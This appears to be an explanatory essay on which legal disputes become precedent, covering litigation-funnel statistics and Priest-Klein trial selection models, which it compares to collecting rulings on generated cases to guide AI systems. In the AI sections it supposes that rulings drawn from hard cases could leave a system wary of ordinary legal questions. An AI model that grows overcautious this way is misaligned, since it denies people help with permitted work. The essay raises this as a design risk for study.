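# Which Disputes Become Precedent, and How the Choice of Generated Cases Skews Rulings for AI

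## How disputes become precedent and how an AI gets rulings

In common-law countries such as the United States and England, courts make part of the law by deciding cases. A precedent is a past decision that later decision-makers are supposed to follow in similar cases. Judges decide only the disputes that people bring to court, and people bring few of their disputes and abandon or settle most of those before judgment. Some researchers now propose to guide artificial intelligence (AI) systems in a similar way, with collections of decided cases, many of which a language model would write. There too, someone chooses the cases before anyone decides them, and that choice may affect the resulting rules.

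### From an injury to a binding opinion

Suppose a shopper slips on a wet supermarket floor, breaks her wrist and loses two weeks' pay. She may blame her own clumsiness and do nothing. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, by Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, calls the earliest steps in a dispute naming, blaming and claiming. A person has to notice that she has been injured, hold someone else responsible, and ask for a remedy. If the supermarket pays at once, the matter is over. If it refuses, she has a dispute, but she may still drop it because a lawyer would cost more than she could win.

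If she has a lawyer, she will probably be offered money, before or after the lawyer files a claim. If she accepts, the dispute ends in a settlement, an agreement that resolves it without a court's decision and leaves no precedent. If she turns down every offer, a judge may still dismiss her claim on a motion (a request to end the case without a trial), for instance because her evidence is too weak. A trial verdict normally binds only her and the supermarket. The case sets a precedent only if the loser appeals the verdict or dismissal and the appeal court decides it in an opinion that binds later courts, and appeal courts often decide cases without such an opinion.

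The Civil Litigation Research Project, which the US Department of Justice commissioned in 1979, measured the early part of this path. In January 1980, its interviewers telephoned about 1,000 randomly chosen households in each of five federal judicial districts and asked whether they had had any of 33 kinds of problem in the previous three years, generally with $1,000 or more at stake. Miller and Sarat, in *Grievances, Claims, and Disputes* (1981), counted a grievance when a household saw a problem and blamed another party for it, a claim when it asked that party for redress, and a dispute when the other party refused or gave way only after some difficulty. They then calculated how many of every 1,000 grievances reached each stage. Torts, shown in the second column of figures, are wrongful injuries to people or property, such as the shopper's fall.

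| Per 1,000 grievances | All types | Torts | Discrimination | Post-divorce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 718 | 857 | 294 | 879 |
| Disputes | 449 | 201 | 216 | 765 |
| Disputes with a lawyer | 103 | 116 | 29 | 588 |
| Court filings | 50 | 38 | 8 | 451 |

So one grievance in twenty reached a court's files. Torts and discrimination both fall below that average, but for opposite reasons. Most people with a tort grievance asked for redress and got it without a fight. The original article reported that they had mostly accepted compromises, but Miller (1983), in *Erratum for "Grievances, Claims, and Disputes"*, found that a programming error had swapped full and partial recovery, and that 85 percent of tort claimants obtained everything they sought. Of the people with a discrimination grievance, seven in ten never made a claim, and 58 percent of those who did got nothing. The injuries missing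 from the court files are therefore largely ones that somebody paid for, while most of the missing discrimination grievances went unanswered. Post-divorce problems, which often need a court order, were more than fifty times as likely as discrimination to end in a filing, so court dockets are a very poor guide to the troubles of American households.

Miller and Sarat warned against treating their survey as definitive. It left out business problems, divorces and inheritances, missed households without a telephone, and covered five districts that were not a random sample of the country. It could not count injuries that nobody had noticed, and it is now more than forty years old. Herbert Kritzer, one of the project's senior staff, later found that for similar types of problem, rates of claiming, disputing, lawyer use and court action were broadly similar across countries, according to *Kritzer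 on Complaining & Claiming*, a post on the dispute-resolution blog Indisputably. The shape of the funnel is therefore probably not peculiar to those five districts, though the exact counts may be.

Filing is far from the end of the losses. Trubek, Grossman and colleagues (1983), in *Civil Litigation Research Project*, sampled 1,649 state and federal court cases from the same districts. Using dismissals as a rough index of settlement, they found that settlement was the commonest ending in every court but one. Trials ended between 1 and 13 percent of the cases, depending on the court. Current federal figures are lower still. U.S. Courts' *Table C-4* lists 407,379 civil cases that ended in the federal district courts in the year to 30 September 2025, of which 1,681, or 0.4 percent, ended during or after a trial. (The earlier sample left out certain kinds of case, so the two sets of numbers do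 not measure a trend.)

In the same year, the twelve regional federal courts of appeals issued a last opinion or final order in 24,318 appeals that they decided on the merits. According to U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*, 85.9 percent of these were unpublished, with shares ranging from 61.9 percent in the First Circuit to 92.2 percent in the Ninth. The public can usually read an unpublished opinion, but it decides the appeal only for the parties and does not bind later courts. About 3,430 published decisions remained in 2025 to add to the precedents of all twelve courts. The unpublished share was similar in the year to September 2018, when U.S. Courts' *Table B-12* gave 88.2 percent overall. Multiplying these percentages would not give the chance that the shopper's case becomes precedent, because the tables count different populations and the appeals include criminal cases. But her chance of making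 law is clearly tiny, and it depends on what she, the supermarket, their lawyers and finally the judges choose to do at each step.

### Why an AI system might need rulings

Developers want an AI system to behave well in situations they cannot list in advance, so, like legislators, they write general instructions. A behaviour specification is a document of principles and rules that developers train an AI system to follow. Some developers call theirs a constitution or a model spec. Anthropic, for example, published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 that drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, among other texts. In Constitutional AI, the training method that goes with it, people write the principles and an AI model applies them to judge possible answers, so people do not have to compare tens of thousands of answers themselves.

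General words allow many different answers. Suppose the shopper asks an AI system whether to accept the supermarket's offer of $800. A specification that calls for helpful, honest and harmless answers could support a plain yes or no, a list of things to weigh, or a refusal with the advice to see a lawyer. The answer the system gives will depend on what it has learned elsewhere about the meaning of "helpful" and "harmless".

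In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), the legal researcher Nicholas Caputo compares an AI model with a judge who has a statute, a stack of precedents and a set of facts that no lawmaker foresaw. He argues that telling a model to be "just" doesn't let anyone predict what it will do in a new situation, because the model fills in the word's meaning from its training data. He points to an experiment in which Anthropic researchers trained a model on little more than the principle of doing what is good for humanity. The model behaved fairly well, and it detected harmfulness even better than a model trained on human feedback, but more specific principles gave the researchers better control over the behaviour those principles named. The researchers also saw a potentially huge problem in letting the AI interpret the principle. Adding more rules helps only so far because, as the legal philosopher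 H. L. A. Hart observed, rules about how to interpret rules are also written in general words.

A decided case settles what a principle's words require on one particular set of facts, which a further rule cannot do. Caputo therefore proposes to supplement the written principles with human decisions on cases that illustrate them. The decisions should come from many contexts and cultural backgrounds. He thinks more diversity is better because it lets a model see what the varied applications of a principle have in common. Some cases should set two principles against each other, so that the model learns which one prevails. To collect the decisions, he suggests Polis, an online deliberation platform that about a thousand people had already used to help draft an experimental constitution for Anthropic. A model would generate examples from the principles, and participants would say how the principles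 apply and why.

A generated case is a situation that a language model writes to test or refine a behaviour specification. The case set is the collection of cases that people or models rule on. A ruling is a verdict on a case, with any reasons given, that developers keep to guide an AI system in later cases. For example, the participants might decide that the system should explain how to value a broken wrist but leave the choice about the $800 to the shopper. That ruling can later serve as an example to reason from or as the source of a rule, and lawyers use precedents in both ways.

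When Caputo wrote, it was unclear how well this would work. A team at the University of Washington was building a repository of cases for the purpose but had not yet used it to train a model. (Caputo discloses that he has since begun collaborating with the team.) He also concedes a difficulty that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised about reasoning by analogy: any two cases are alike and unlike in endless ways, so a set of rulings does not by itself determine how a model will extend them. In the ruling about the $800, the feature that matters might be the size of the offer, the seriousness of the injury, or simply that the question was a legal one.

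Caputo's objection to the Washington design bears more directly on how cases get picked. In that design, legal experts say which features of a case matter, and a language model writes cases that vary those features. Caputo objects that the experts have narrowed the field before anyone else has a say. He would rather have the public choose principles and a model write examples at the edges of their meaning. That removes the experts' filter but adds another, because a set of edge cases leaves out the plain ones by design. Even a very diverse set need not resemble what people usually ask, since it gives rare situations much more than their share. Variety may still suit Caputo's purpose, which is to pin down what the principles mean, and he does not claim that the cases would mirror everyday requests.

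### Two chains and a selection effect

The two routes have the same order of steps, with different people at each.

| | Courts | AI system with rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the cases | People and organisations with real grievances | A language model, sometimes starting from real cases |
| Who filters them | The parties, by dropping or settling; judges, by dismissing claims and choosing which opinions to publish | Whoever writes the selection rule |
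| Who decides | Judges and juries | Experts, members of the public or another AI model |
| What remains for later cases | Published opinions of appeal courts | Rulings in the case set |

The selection rule in the right-hand column is the procedure that decides which candidate cases enter the case set. Court cases are selected without a written rule, through thousands of private decisions about money, time and patience, made by people who are not trying to give judges a useful sample. A developer chooses the selection rule and can keep the rejected candidates, whereas the Civil Litigation Research Project had to phone some 5,000 households to learn about disputes that never reached court. But court cases come from real events, such as the shopper's fall, while a generated case may describe something no user will ever ask. The candidates can therefore differ from real requests before any are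 discarded.

A selection effect is a difference between the cases that get decided and all the cases that could have been, caused by how the decided ones are picked. In a made-up example, 1,000 people fall on wet shop floors, and a court holds the shop liable if the puddle had been there for more than twenty minutes. Twenty minutes is the decision standard, the point on a scale of facts at which the verdict flips. In 900 of the falls, the puddle was either a minute old or several hours old, and everyone can foresee the verdict. The other 100 are boundary cases, in which the puddle had been there for about twenty minutes and informed people predict different verdicts. Shops pay the clear winners and the clear losers give up, so only 10 of the 900 clear cases reach judgment, while 50 of the 100 boundary cases do. Boundary cases therefore make up 10 percent of all the falls but 83 percent of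 the 60 cases the court decides.

Any trouble starts when somebody generalises from the decided cases. Judges who see many cases that depend on the shop's cleaning records might reasonably require detailed records in every claim. That rule suits most of the cases before them, but in the full population it would add work to 900 claims that the parties could have resolved without it. This can happen even if all 60 verdicts are right. The small number of decisions isn't the cause either, since 60 falls chosen at random would include only about six boundary cases.

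Scholars disagree about whether real disputes drop out in this pattern, and the best-known model is by the legal scholar George Priest and the economist Benjamin Klein. With generated cases, someone may produce the pattern on purpose by asking a language model for hard situations. Suppose a developer collects rulings on 1,000 difficult requests for legal advice, and caution is the right answer in most of them. The system will then meet ordinary use, meaning the mix of situations a deployed AI system encounters. Much of that may be as simple as a question about where to find a claim form. The rulings could leave such answers unchanged and help only where help was needed, which is the best argument for using human judgment on hard cases. They could also make the system wary of legal questions in general. For both courts and AI systems, the question is what can go wrong when rulings on selected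 cases govern unselected ones.

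## Models of which disputes go to trial

The proportions in the wet-floor example, where half of the boundary cases reached judgment and hardly any of the clear ones did, were only an illustration. In *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Priest and Klein (1984) tried to derive such a pattern from the two parties' interests and to predict how many of the resulting trials plaintiffs would win. Klerman and Lee, in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, consider the article's lasting contribution to be the trial selection hypothesis, the claim that tried disputes are not a random sample of all disputes. Many people remember the article for its prediction that plaintiffs win half of all trials, but that prediction holds in far fewer models than the trial selection hypothesis does, and court records give it only modest support.

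### From facts to odds

Priest and Klein place each dispute at a point y on a line, where y measures how far the defendant's conduct fell short. In the shopper's case, y can be the age of the puddle in minutes, and the decision standard, y∗, is 20. The court in this model sees the true facts and makes no mistakes, so the shopper is certain to win if the puddle was more than twenty minutes old and certain to lose if it was fresher.

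The parties know the standard but have to guess the age of the puddle. She may go by the dirty footprints in it, and the supermarket by its cleaning log. Each guess has a random error that follows a normal distribution centred on zero. The standard deviation, σ, is the same for both sides. In this example it is five minutes, so about two-thirds of guesses fall within five minutes of the true age.

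Each party knows that its guess may be off, and so turns the guess into odds. If the shopper's best guess is exactly twenty minutes, she gives herself a 50 percent chance, because the true age is as likely to lie above her guess as below it. The general formula is

Pp = Φ((yp − y∗)/σ)

where yp is her guess, Pp is the chance she gives herself, and Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. The supermarket uses the same formula to turn its own guess, yd, into Pd, the chance that it gives her. If it guesses fifteen minutes, it is one standard deviation short of the standard, and Pd comes to 16 percent. The two guesses are five minutes apart and the odds are 34 percentage points apart.

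If both guesses are ten minutes lower, she thinks the puddle was ten minutes old and the supermarket thinks five. The guesses are still five minutes apart, but both sides now expect her to lose. She gives herself a 2.3 percent chance and the supermarket gives her 0.1 percent, a gap of about 2 points. Klerman and Lee, who use the same two positions on the curve, explain that the model's selection effect arises because a disagreement about the facts shifts the odds a lot near the standard and very little far from it.

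Most later models leave out the facts and start from the chance of winning. Klerman and Lee suggest that Priest and Klein may have had a technical reason for starting from the facts. A party whose true chance of winning is 1 percent cannot underestimate it by ten percentage points, so errors in estimating that chance can't be equally large at every level, while errors in placing a case on an unbounded line of facts can.

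### When settlement fails

A gap in odds leads to a trial only if it outweighs what the parties would save by settling. The calculation uses a few amounts of money, shown here with made-up values for the shopper's case.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| J | Damages if the plaintiff wins | $30,000 |
| Cp, Cd | Plaintiff's and defendant's cost of a trial | $6,000 each |
| Sp, Sd | Plaintiff's and defendant's cost of settling | $1,000 each |
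| C | Both trial costs together (Cp + Cd) | $12,000 |
| S | Both settlement costs together (Sp + Sd) | $2,000 |

The least the shopper will accept is PpJ − Cp + Sp. This is what she expects to win at trial, less the cost of the trial, plus the cost of settling, which she would have to cover out of the settlement. The most the supermarket will pay is PdJ + Cd − Sd. If her minimum is higher than its maximum, no settlement suits them both and they go to trial. Rearranging the terms gives the condition for a trial:

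Pp − Pd > (C − S)/J

The right-hand side is the saving from settlement as a share of the damages. In the example it is one-third, which is also the value Priest and Klein used in their simulations. When the guesses are twenty and fifteen minutes, the shopper wants at least $10,000 and the supermarket will pay at most about $9,760, so they go to trial. When the guesses are ten and five minutes, a trial would cost her more than she expects to win, and the supermarket would pay up to about $5,000 to avoid one, so they settle.

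William Landes, Richard Posner and John Gould had worked out this condition in the early 1970s, but they took the parties' odds as given. The condition leaves several things out. People may fail to agree on a price that would suit them both, for instance because each holds out for more, but Priest and Klein assume that the parties always agree. They also assume that the plaintiff's threat to go to trial is always credible. That is hard to believe in the ten-and-five case, where the supermarket would be paying a plaintiff who would lose money by going to trial.

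Another objection is that the parties in the model never share what they know. If the shopper and the supermarket began with the same view of such cases and shared all their evidence honestly, they would agree on the odds and never need a trial. Lee and Klerman (2016), in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses*, answer that it is unclear what would make either side tell the truth. They add that people who start with different beliefs can know each other's opinions fully and still disagree. The second answer seems more useful for real lawsuits, where both sides often see much the same documents before trial and still disagree about the likely outcome.

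The value of one-third is also questionable. Priest and Klein took it from the usual contingent fee, the share of the money that an American plaintiff's lawyer keeps. But as Klerman and Lee point out, a client whose lawyer keeps a third of either a verdict or a settlement saves nothing by settling. The fee also leaves out the defendant's costs.

If the condition and the value of one-third are right, they determine the chance of a trial at every point on the line. A dispute exactly on the standard goes to trial about 22 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent at one standard deviation from it and about 4 percent at two. Even the closest disputes usually settle, because a trial requires the plaintiff to rate the plaintiff's case much more highly than the defendant does. By chance, the two parties often roughly agree, or are both too pessimistic about their own prospects.

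### Why plaintiffs might win half

A simplified version shows how the selection of close cases affects the win rate. Suppose that disputes follow a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the decision standard is 0. Most defendants have behaved well enough to meet the standard, so plaintiffs would win only 16 percent of disputes if all of them went to trial. Now suppose that only disputes within a certain distance of the standard go to trial.

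| Distance from the standard | Share of disputes tried | Plaintiffs' win rate at trial |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 16% |
| Up to 0.5 | 24% | 38% |
| Up to 0.2 | 10% | 45% |
| Up to 0.05 | 2% | 49% |

The curve slopes downward at 0, so there are always somewhat more losing claims just below the standard than winning claims just above it. But over a narrow strip the slope makes little difference, and the two groups are almost equal. The rest of the curve, including the many weak claims far to the left, no longer matters.

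The sharp cut-off is a simplification. In Priest and Klein's model, the chance of a trial falls gradually with distance, as the figures of 22, 15 and 4 percent show, so some fairly clear disputes still reach court. With this gradual decline and a threshold of one-third, plaintiffs win about 31 percent of trials when the standard deviation of the parties' errors is 0.5, about 41 percent when it is 0.2, and about 48 percent when it is 0.05. The win rate still approaches one half as the errors shrink, but it never reaches it, because parties who made no errors would agree on the outcome and always settle.

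### Five hypotheses and the proofs of 2016

Priest and Klein made their argument with graphs and simulations, and for three decades it was not quite clear what they had claimed or whether their conclusions followed. Klerman and Lee distinguish five hypotheses. They had already tested the first four mathematically in a 2016 article and dealt with the fifth in 2014.

| Hypothesis | Claim | Status in Priest and Klein's own model |
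|---|---|---|
| Trial selection | Tried disputes are not a random sample of all disputes | Proved |
| Fifty-percent limit | With equal stakes, plaintiffs' win rate at trial approaches one half as the parties predict verdicts more accurately | Proved |
| Fifty-percent bias | With equal stakes, the win rate at trial is closer to one half than it would be if every dispute went to trial | True if predictions are very accurate, otherwise only for some mixes of disputes |
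| Asymmetric stakes | The side with more at stake wins more than half of the trials | Proved for increasingly accurate predictions |
| No inferences | The win rate at trial reveals nothing about the law or the people who apply it | False under plausible assumptions |

The proof of the fifty-percent limit makes the narrow-strip argument exact. Let z be a dispute's distance from the standard in units of σ, so that z = (y − y∗)/σ. Let Π(z) be the chance that a dispute at that distance goes to trial, and let g be the curve that describes how common each kind of dispute is. Plaintiffs win the trials with z above zero, so their win rate is

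W = ∫₀^∞ Π(z) g(σz + y∗) dz ÷ ∫₋∞^∞ Π(z) g(σz + y∗) dz

The curve Π is symmetric, so a dispute two units above the standard is exactly as likely to go to trial as one two units below. As σ shrinks towards zero, σz + y∗ moves towards y∗ for every value of z. The factor g therefore approaches the same number everywhere and cancels out, leaving half the area under a symmetric curve divided by the whole area, which is one half. This division is meaningful only if the whole area is finite, which is the difficult part to prove. Lee and Klerman do so by showing that Π falls at least as fast as 1/z² far from the standard.

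The proof also requires g to be positive and continuous at the standard. Continuity could fail in practice. If supermarkets know about the twenty-minute rule and send a cleaner round every nineteen minutes, puddles older than twenty minutes will be rare, and there might be four disputes just below the standard for each one just above it. Plaintiffs would then win about 20 percent of trials, however accurate everyone's predictions were.

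A shopper who knows that most people in her position lose should lower her estimate of winning for that reason alone, but the formula for Pp doesn't account for this. Gelbach (2016), in *The Reduced Form of Litigation Models and the Plaintiff's Win Rate*, believes that Priest and Klein made a mathematical mistake here. The omission matters little for the limit, since Lee and Klerman proved their results both with the original formula and with parties who adjust for how common each kind of dispute is.

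The fifty-percent bias hypothesis is weaker because it concerns parties who still make sizeable errors, so the strip of tried disputes is wide and the mix of disputes within it affects the win rate. In a set of 1,000 disputes, 400 might be clear wins for the plaintiff, 400 clear losses, and 200 close to the standard. If plaintiffs deserve to win 60 of those 200, they would win 46 percent of all the disputes but only 30 percent of the close ones, so trying only the close ones would move the win rate away from one half. Lee and Klerman show that the hypothesis holds for symmetric distributions with a certain smooth shape, such as the bell curve.

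How much the fifty-percent limit matters in practice depends on how accurately litigants predict verdicts. Priest and Klein thought litigants were very accurate, because only about 1 percent of American cases went to trial and they assumed the other 99 percent had settled. But judges end many cases on motions. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds, and in other countries it is often 20 percent or lower. At settlement rates this low, parties probably don't predict verdicts very accurately, so real cases rarely come close to the limit.

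### Unequal stakes

Priest and Klein expected a win rate of one half only when both sides have the same amount at stake. A supermarket, for example, may worry that if it loses to one shopper, others will sue. If it expects those extra claims to cost $30,000, it stands to lose $60,000 from a verdict that would award the shopper $30,000.

To allow for this, let J be the defendant's loss and αJ the plaintiff's gain. The condition for a trial becomes αPp − Pd > (C − S)/J. In the example α is 0.5, and the right-hand side falls to one-sixth because J has doubled. The guesses of twenty and fifteen minutes, which led to a trial when the stakes were equal, now lead to a settlement, because the supermarket will pay up to about $14,500 and the shopper will still accept $10,000. If she still guesses twenty minutes, a trial will happen only if the supermarket puts her chance of winning below about 8 percent.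 It will usually be that confident only when the puddle really was fresh. In most trials, therefore, the facts fall on the defendant's side of the standard, and plaintiffs win fewer than half of them.

The plaintiff can also have more at stake than the defendant. If a court declares a patent invalid, for example, its owner can no longer sue anyone else who copies the invention. Lee and Klerman find that in the extreme this sends clear cases to trial, although the model is known for predicting that such cases settle. Once α exceeds 1 + (C − S)/J, the plaintiff demands more to settle than the defendant could lose by going to trial, even when both are sure that the plaintiff will win. Cases that the plaintiff is certain to win then all go to trial, and the plaintiff's win rate rises towards 100 percent as predictions improve.

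### When one side knows more

In Priest and Klein's model, both parties guess equally well, but in real disputes one side often knows more. The supermarket may have a video of the puddle forming, while the shopper knows only how such disputes tend to turn out. In the 1980s, several economists used game theory to model how parties bargain under this imbalance.

In the models of Ivan P'ng and Lucian Bebchuk, the side that knows less makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose half of the supermarkets in such disputes have an 80 percent chance of losing at trial and the other half have a 20 percent chance. Each supermarket knows its own odds, but the shopper does not. If every dispute went to trial, plaintiffs would win 50 percent of them. Damages are $30,000 as before. For simplicity, assume a trial costs each side $5,000 and a settlement costs nothing.

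A supermarket with an 80 percent chance of losing will pay up to $29,000 to avoid a trial, and one with a 20 percent chance will pay up to $11,000. If the shopper demands $11,000, every supermarket accepts. If she demands $29,000, the half that would probably lose accept, and the rest go to trial, which is worth an average of $1,000 to her. The higher demand brings her an average of $15,000, so she makes it. Only the supermarkets that would probably win go to trial, so plaintiffs win 20 percent of trials instead of the 50 percent they would win if every dispute were tried.

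The result depends on the cost of a trial. If the two sides' combined costs exceeded 60 percent of the damages, the shopper would do better to ask for the lower sum, and there would be no trials. The result also depends on who has the information. If the shoppers knew their own odds and the supermarket had to make the offer, it would offer $1,000, the lowest amount that a shopper with a 20 percent chance would accept. The shoppers with an 80 percent chance would refuse, so plaintiffs would win 80 percent of trials, even though the underlying disputes had not changed.

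In *Asymmetric Information and the Selection of Disputes for Litigation*, Hylton (1993) used this kind of reasoning to predict that plaintiffs should win less than half of trials in areas of law where defendants know more, and more than half where plaintiffs do. In *Any Frequency of Plaintiff Victory at Trial Is Possible*, Shavell (1996) showed that in a simple and widely used model of this type, plaintiffs' win rate at trial can take any value, and the rate at which they would have won the settled cases can take any other value. In the example, if the stronger supermarkets had a 40 percent chance of losing instead of 20, the shopper would still make the higher demand, and plaintiffs would win 40 percent of trials.

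Bebchuk's original model has a range of defendants instead of two groups. Defendants whose chance of losing is below some cut-off refuse the plaintiff's demand, and those above it accept. With the costs just given, a demand of $20,000 would put the cut-off at 50 percent. Those who refuse include defendants who are almost certain to win, so some of the clearest disputes go to trial, which is the opposite of what happens in Priest and Klein's model.

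Jennifer Reinganum and Louis Wilde reversed the bargaining, so that the side that knows more makes the offer. A supermarket with a strong defence then wants to offer very little, but so does one with a weak defence that wants to look strong. The shopper protects herself by turning down low offers more often, which makes bluffing risky. *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (Klerman and Lee, 2014) adapts the model to disputes about liability, and in that version a trial becomes steadily more likely as the plaintiff's chance of winning falls. According to the formula that Gelbach gives for that version, when trial costs are a third of the damages, a defendant with an 80 percent chance of losing goes to trial about 45 percent of the time, and one with a 20 percent chance does so about 91 percent of the time.

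All these models support the trial selection hypothesis, since the disputes that reach trial differ sharply from those that settle. *Maybe there Is No Bias in the Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (Helland, Klerman and Lee, 2018) is a partial exception, as it found settlements and judgments in New York data so similar that there may have been little selection. Taken together, though, the models don't support the idea that tried cases are mostly hard ones. In Priest and Klein's model with equal stakes, judges see mainly disputes that either side might have won, while in Bebchuk's they also see plenty of easy ones, nearly all of them easy for the same side. How precedent differs from ordinary disputes therefore depends on which model fits those disputes.

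Honest disagreement and private information should produce the most different win rates where trials are rare. According to *Reconciling Asymmetric Information and Divergent Expectations Theories of Litigation*, as the share of cases that go to trial falls, plaintiffs' win rate should tend towards 50 percent if trials come from honest disagreement, and towards 0 or 100 percent if they come from private information. A low win rate alone does not show that private information is the cause, because unequal stakes can also produce one. For example, doctors who face malpractice claims usually know more than their patients about what went wrong, and they also have a reputation to lose, so both explanations predict that they will win most of their trials.

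### When both sides know something

One party rarely knows everything while the other knows nothing. *Litigation and Selection with Correlated Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Klerman, Lee and Liu, 2018) gives the example of a dismissed worker who sues for discrimination. She may know more about how her supervisor treated her, and the employer may know more about how her work compared with her colleagues' work. Each side can also find out some of what the other knows, so their estimates tend to be correlated.

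Klerman, Lee and Liu kept Priest and Klein's line of facts and noisy estimates but specified how the parties bargain, and they let each party take account of how common different disputes are. In most versions, close cases were still the most likely to go to trial, but the plaintiffs' win rate varied much more between versions. If the plaintiff makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand, she settles nearly all the cases she would probably lose and those she is almost sure to win. The cases that go to trial are those she is likely, but not very likely, to win, so plaintiffs win more than half of them. If the defendant makes the offer, plaintiffs win less than half. Klerman, Lee and Liu therefore warn against concluding from a lopsided win rate that the tried cases were lopsided, since they may have been close cases that leaned slightly to one side.

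A win rate of 50 percent doesn't show that courts are hearing close cases, either. Klerman and colleagues discuss a model by Daniel Friedman and Donald Wittman in which each side has its own information and submits a sealed offer. If trials are expensive, close cases go to trial, as in Priest and Klein's model. If trials are cheap, extreme cases do. Plaintiffs still win half of those trials, because the very weak claims exactly balance the very strong ones.

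Gelbach shows that accurate predictions don't guarantee the fifty-percent result either. Suppose that in 980 of 1,000 disputes, both sides correctly predict the verdict and settle. In another ten, both sides are too pessimistic, and they also settle. In the last ten, each side is sure it will win, and they go to trial. The parties' predictions are very accurate overall, but if the defendant is right in nine of the ten trials, plaintiffs win only 10 percent of them. Plaintiffs win half of trials only if the two sides are right equally often when both expect to win. Priest and Klein's model guarantees this by assuming symmetric errors, but nothing guarantees it in real disputes.

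Gelbach also proves that Priest and Klein's approach can reproduce the trials and verdicts of any rival model, provided that costs and stakes can vary freely from case to case. The general form of the model therefore matters less than it seems to. The models' predictions differ because they rest on different assumptions about who knows what, how much each side stands to lose and who makes the settlement offer. The right assumptions probably differ between a lawsuit over a fall in a supermarket and a patent suit.

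### What win rates still reveal about the law

If selection were as strong as Priest and Klein believed, a researcher could learn nothing about the law from the share of trials that plaintiffs win. If a court made it much easier to sue, the parties would settle a different set of disputes and go to trial over the ones near the new standard, so the win rate would stay close to one half.

Klerman and Lee replied in 2014 that selection is only partial, so it reduces changes in the win rate without erasing them. In the bell-curve example above, suppose a court moves the decision standard from 0 to −0.5, so that plaintiffs would win 31 percent of all disputes instead of 16 percent. If only disputes within 0.05 of the standard go to trial, the win rate at trial rises from 48.8 to 49.4 percent, and a researcher would need more than 100,000 trials before the change and as many after it to detect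 the rise reliably. If disputes within 0.5 go to trial, the win rate rises from 38 to 44 percent, and about 1,100 trials on each side of the change would be enough. The wider strip is more realistic, given how far real litigants seem to be from the limit. Klerman and Lee concluded that, under a wide range of plausible assumptions, a large enough shift of the law towards plaintiffs produces a rise in their win rate that is detectable in samples of reasonable size.

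The models with private information can give the same result. If a new rule raised every supermarket's chance of losing by ten points, the two groups would face 90 and 30 percent, and the win rate at trial would rise from 20 to 30 percent. That rate would still be far below the share of all disputes that plaintiffs deserve to win, but both would have risen by ten points. A different rule might move some supermarkets from the stronger group to the weaker one, so that 60 percent of them had an 80 percent chance of losing. Plaintiffs would then deserve to win 56 percent of all disputes instead of 50, but the win rate at trial would remain at 20 percent.

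A researcher who sees only the trials cannot tell which sort of change took place. Gelbach objects to Klerman and Lee's conclusion on similar grounds. He accepts that win rates follow the law under certain conditions, but thinks these conditions are so hard to check that assuming them is little better than assuming selection has no effect. Lee and Klerman themselves report that a shift in the law towards plaintiffs may lower plaintiffs' win rate if the parties know how common each kind of dispute is and predict verdicts very accurately. A rise in the win rate is thus some evidence that the law has shifted towards plaintiffs, and stronger evidence if the researcher also knows that the mix of disputes and the parties' stakes stayed much the same.

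Changes in damages are harder to infer from the win rate than changes in the standard, because Klerman and Lee found that they can raise or lower it. If the shopper's damages doubled to $60,000 and costs stayed the same, the threshold for a trial would drop from one-third to one-sixth. More disputes would go to trial, including some further from the standard. Where most claims are weak, as in the bell-curve example, plaintiffs would lose most of the additional trials, and their win rate would fall even though the law had become more generous to them.

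## Models of how litigation changes legal rules

A trial gives a court the chance to keep the existing rule or replace it, so which disputes reach trial can affect the law as well as the win rate. If people litigate some rules more often than others, those rules will also change more often. In two 1977 articles, the economist Paul Rubin and George Priest argued that this improves the law, because people litigate inefficient rules more often than efficient ones. In their view, courts therefore replace inefficient rules more often, even if no judge cares about efficiency. Later writers have attached many conditions to this claim, and some have asked how courts can learn the right rule from the few cases they see.

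### Why bad rules might come to court more often

In this literature, a rule is efficient if it keeps total costs as low as possible, whoever pays them. For accidents, Miceli (2008), in *Legal Change and the Social Value of Lawsuits*, adds up the cost of precautions, the harm from accidents that still happen, and the cost of litigation. Miceli (2010), in *Judicial versus "Natural" Selection of Legal Rules*, gives an example in which $100 of precautions would prevent a one-in-four chance of a $500 loss. The precautions are worth taking because the expected loss is $125. If the accident would cost only $300, the expected loss is $75 and it is cheaper to accept the risk. So if the precaution is extra mopping, an efficient rule gets the supermarket to mop in the $500 case but not in the $300 case. Such a rule may still be unfair to whoever bears the remaining losses.

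Richard Posner had already argued that judges make the law efficient on purpose. He thought they could do little to change how wealth is divided, so they might as well try to increase total wealth. Rubin and Priest looked for an explanation that did not depend on what judges want, and each proposed a different one.

In Rubin's model, the parties expect the same rule to apply to them again. Suppose supermarkets are never liable for falls, and a supermarket chain is in a dispute with a health insurer that covers injured shoppers. Both expect 10,000 more spills like the one in the $500 example. If a court made supermarkets liable, the chain would spend $1 million on mopping and the insurer would save $1.25 million. Settling this one case would leave the wasteful rule in place. A trial with a 50 percent chance of changing the rule is therefore worth $125,000 to the two sides together, and they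 will go to trial if it costs them less than that. If supermarkets were already liable, a change would save the chain $1 million and cost the insurer $1.25 million, so they would do better to settle. As Miceli points out, Rubin's mechanism works only if the parties have a stake in future cases. Parties who agree about the odds and will never face the rule again would settle every case, and the law would never change.

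Priest's model allows for parties who are strangers and will never go to court again, as long as they disagree about the odds of winning. He argued that inefficient rules lead to greater losses, so disputes under them involve more money. As the previous section showed, a smaller disagreement is enough to prevent a settlement when the stakes are higher.

Priest's prediction can fail, though. Miceli compares a rule of no liability with strict liability, under which people pay for any accident they cause. Strict liability makes people more careful, so there are fewer accidents to sue over. But it also gives victims a better chance of winning, which makes them less willing to settle. Suppose there are 100 accidents under no liability, and 10 percent lead to a trial because some victims hope the judge will abandon the rule. Under strict liability there are 60 accidents, and 20 percent lead to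 a trial. Courts then hear 10 challenges to no liability and 12 to strict liability, even though strict liability leads to fewer accidents. Miceli adds that trials are a cost too, so a rule that causes many of them is less efficient. To that extent, frequent challenges still move the law toward efficient rules.

### Two rules and a coin toss

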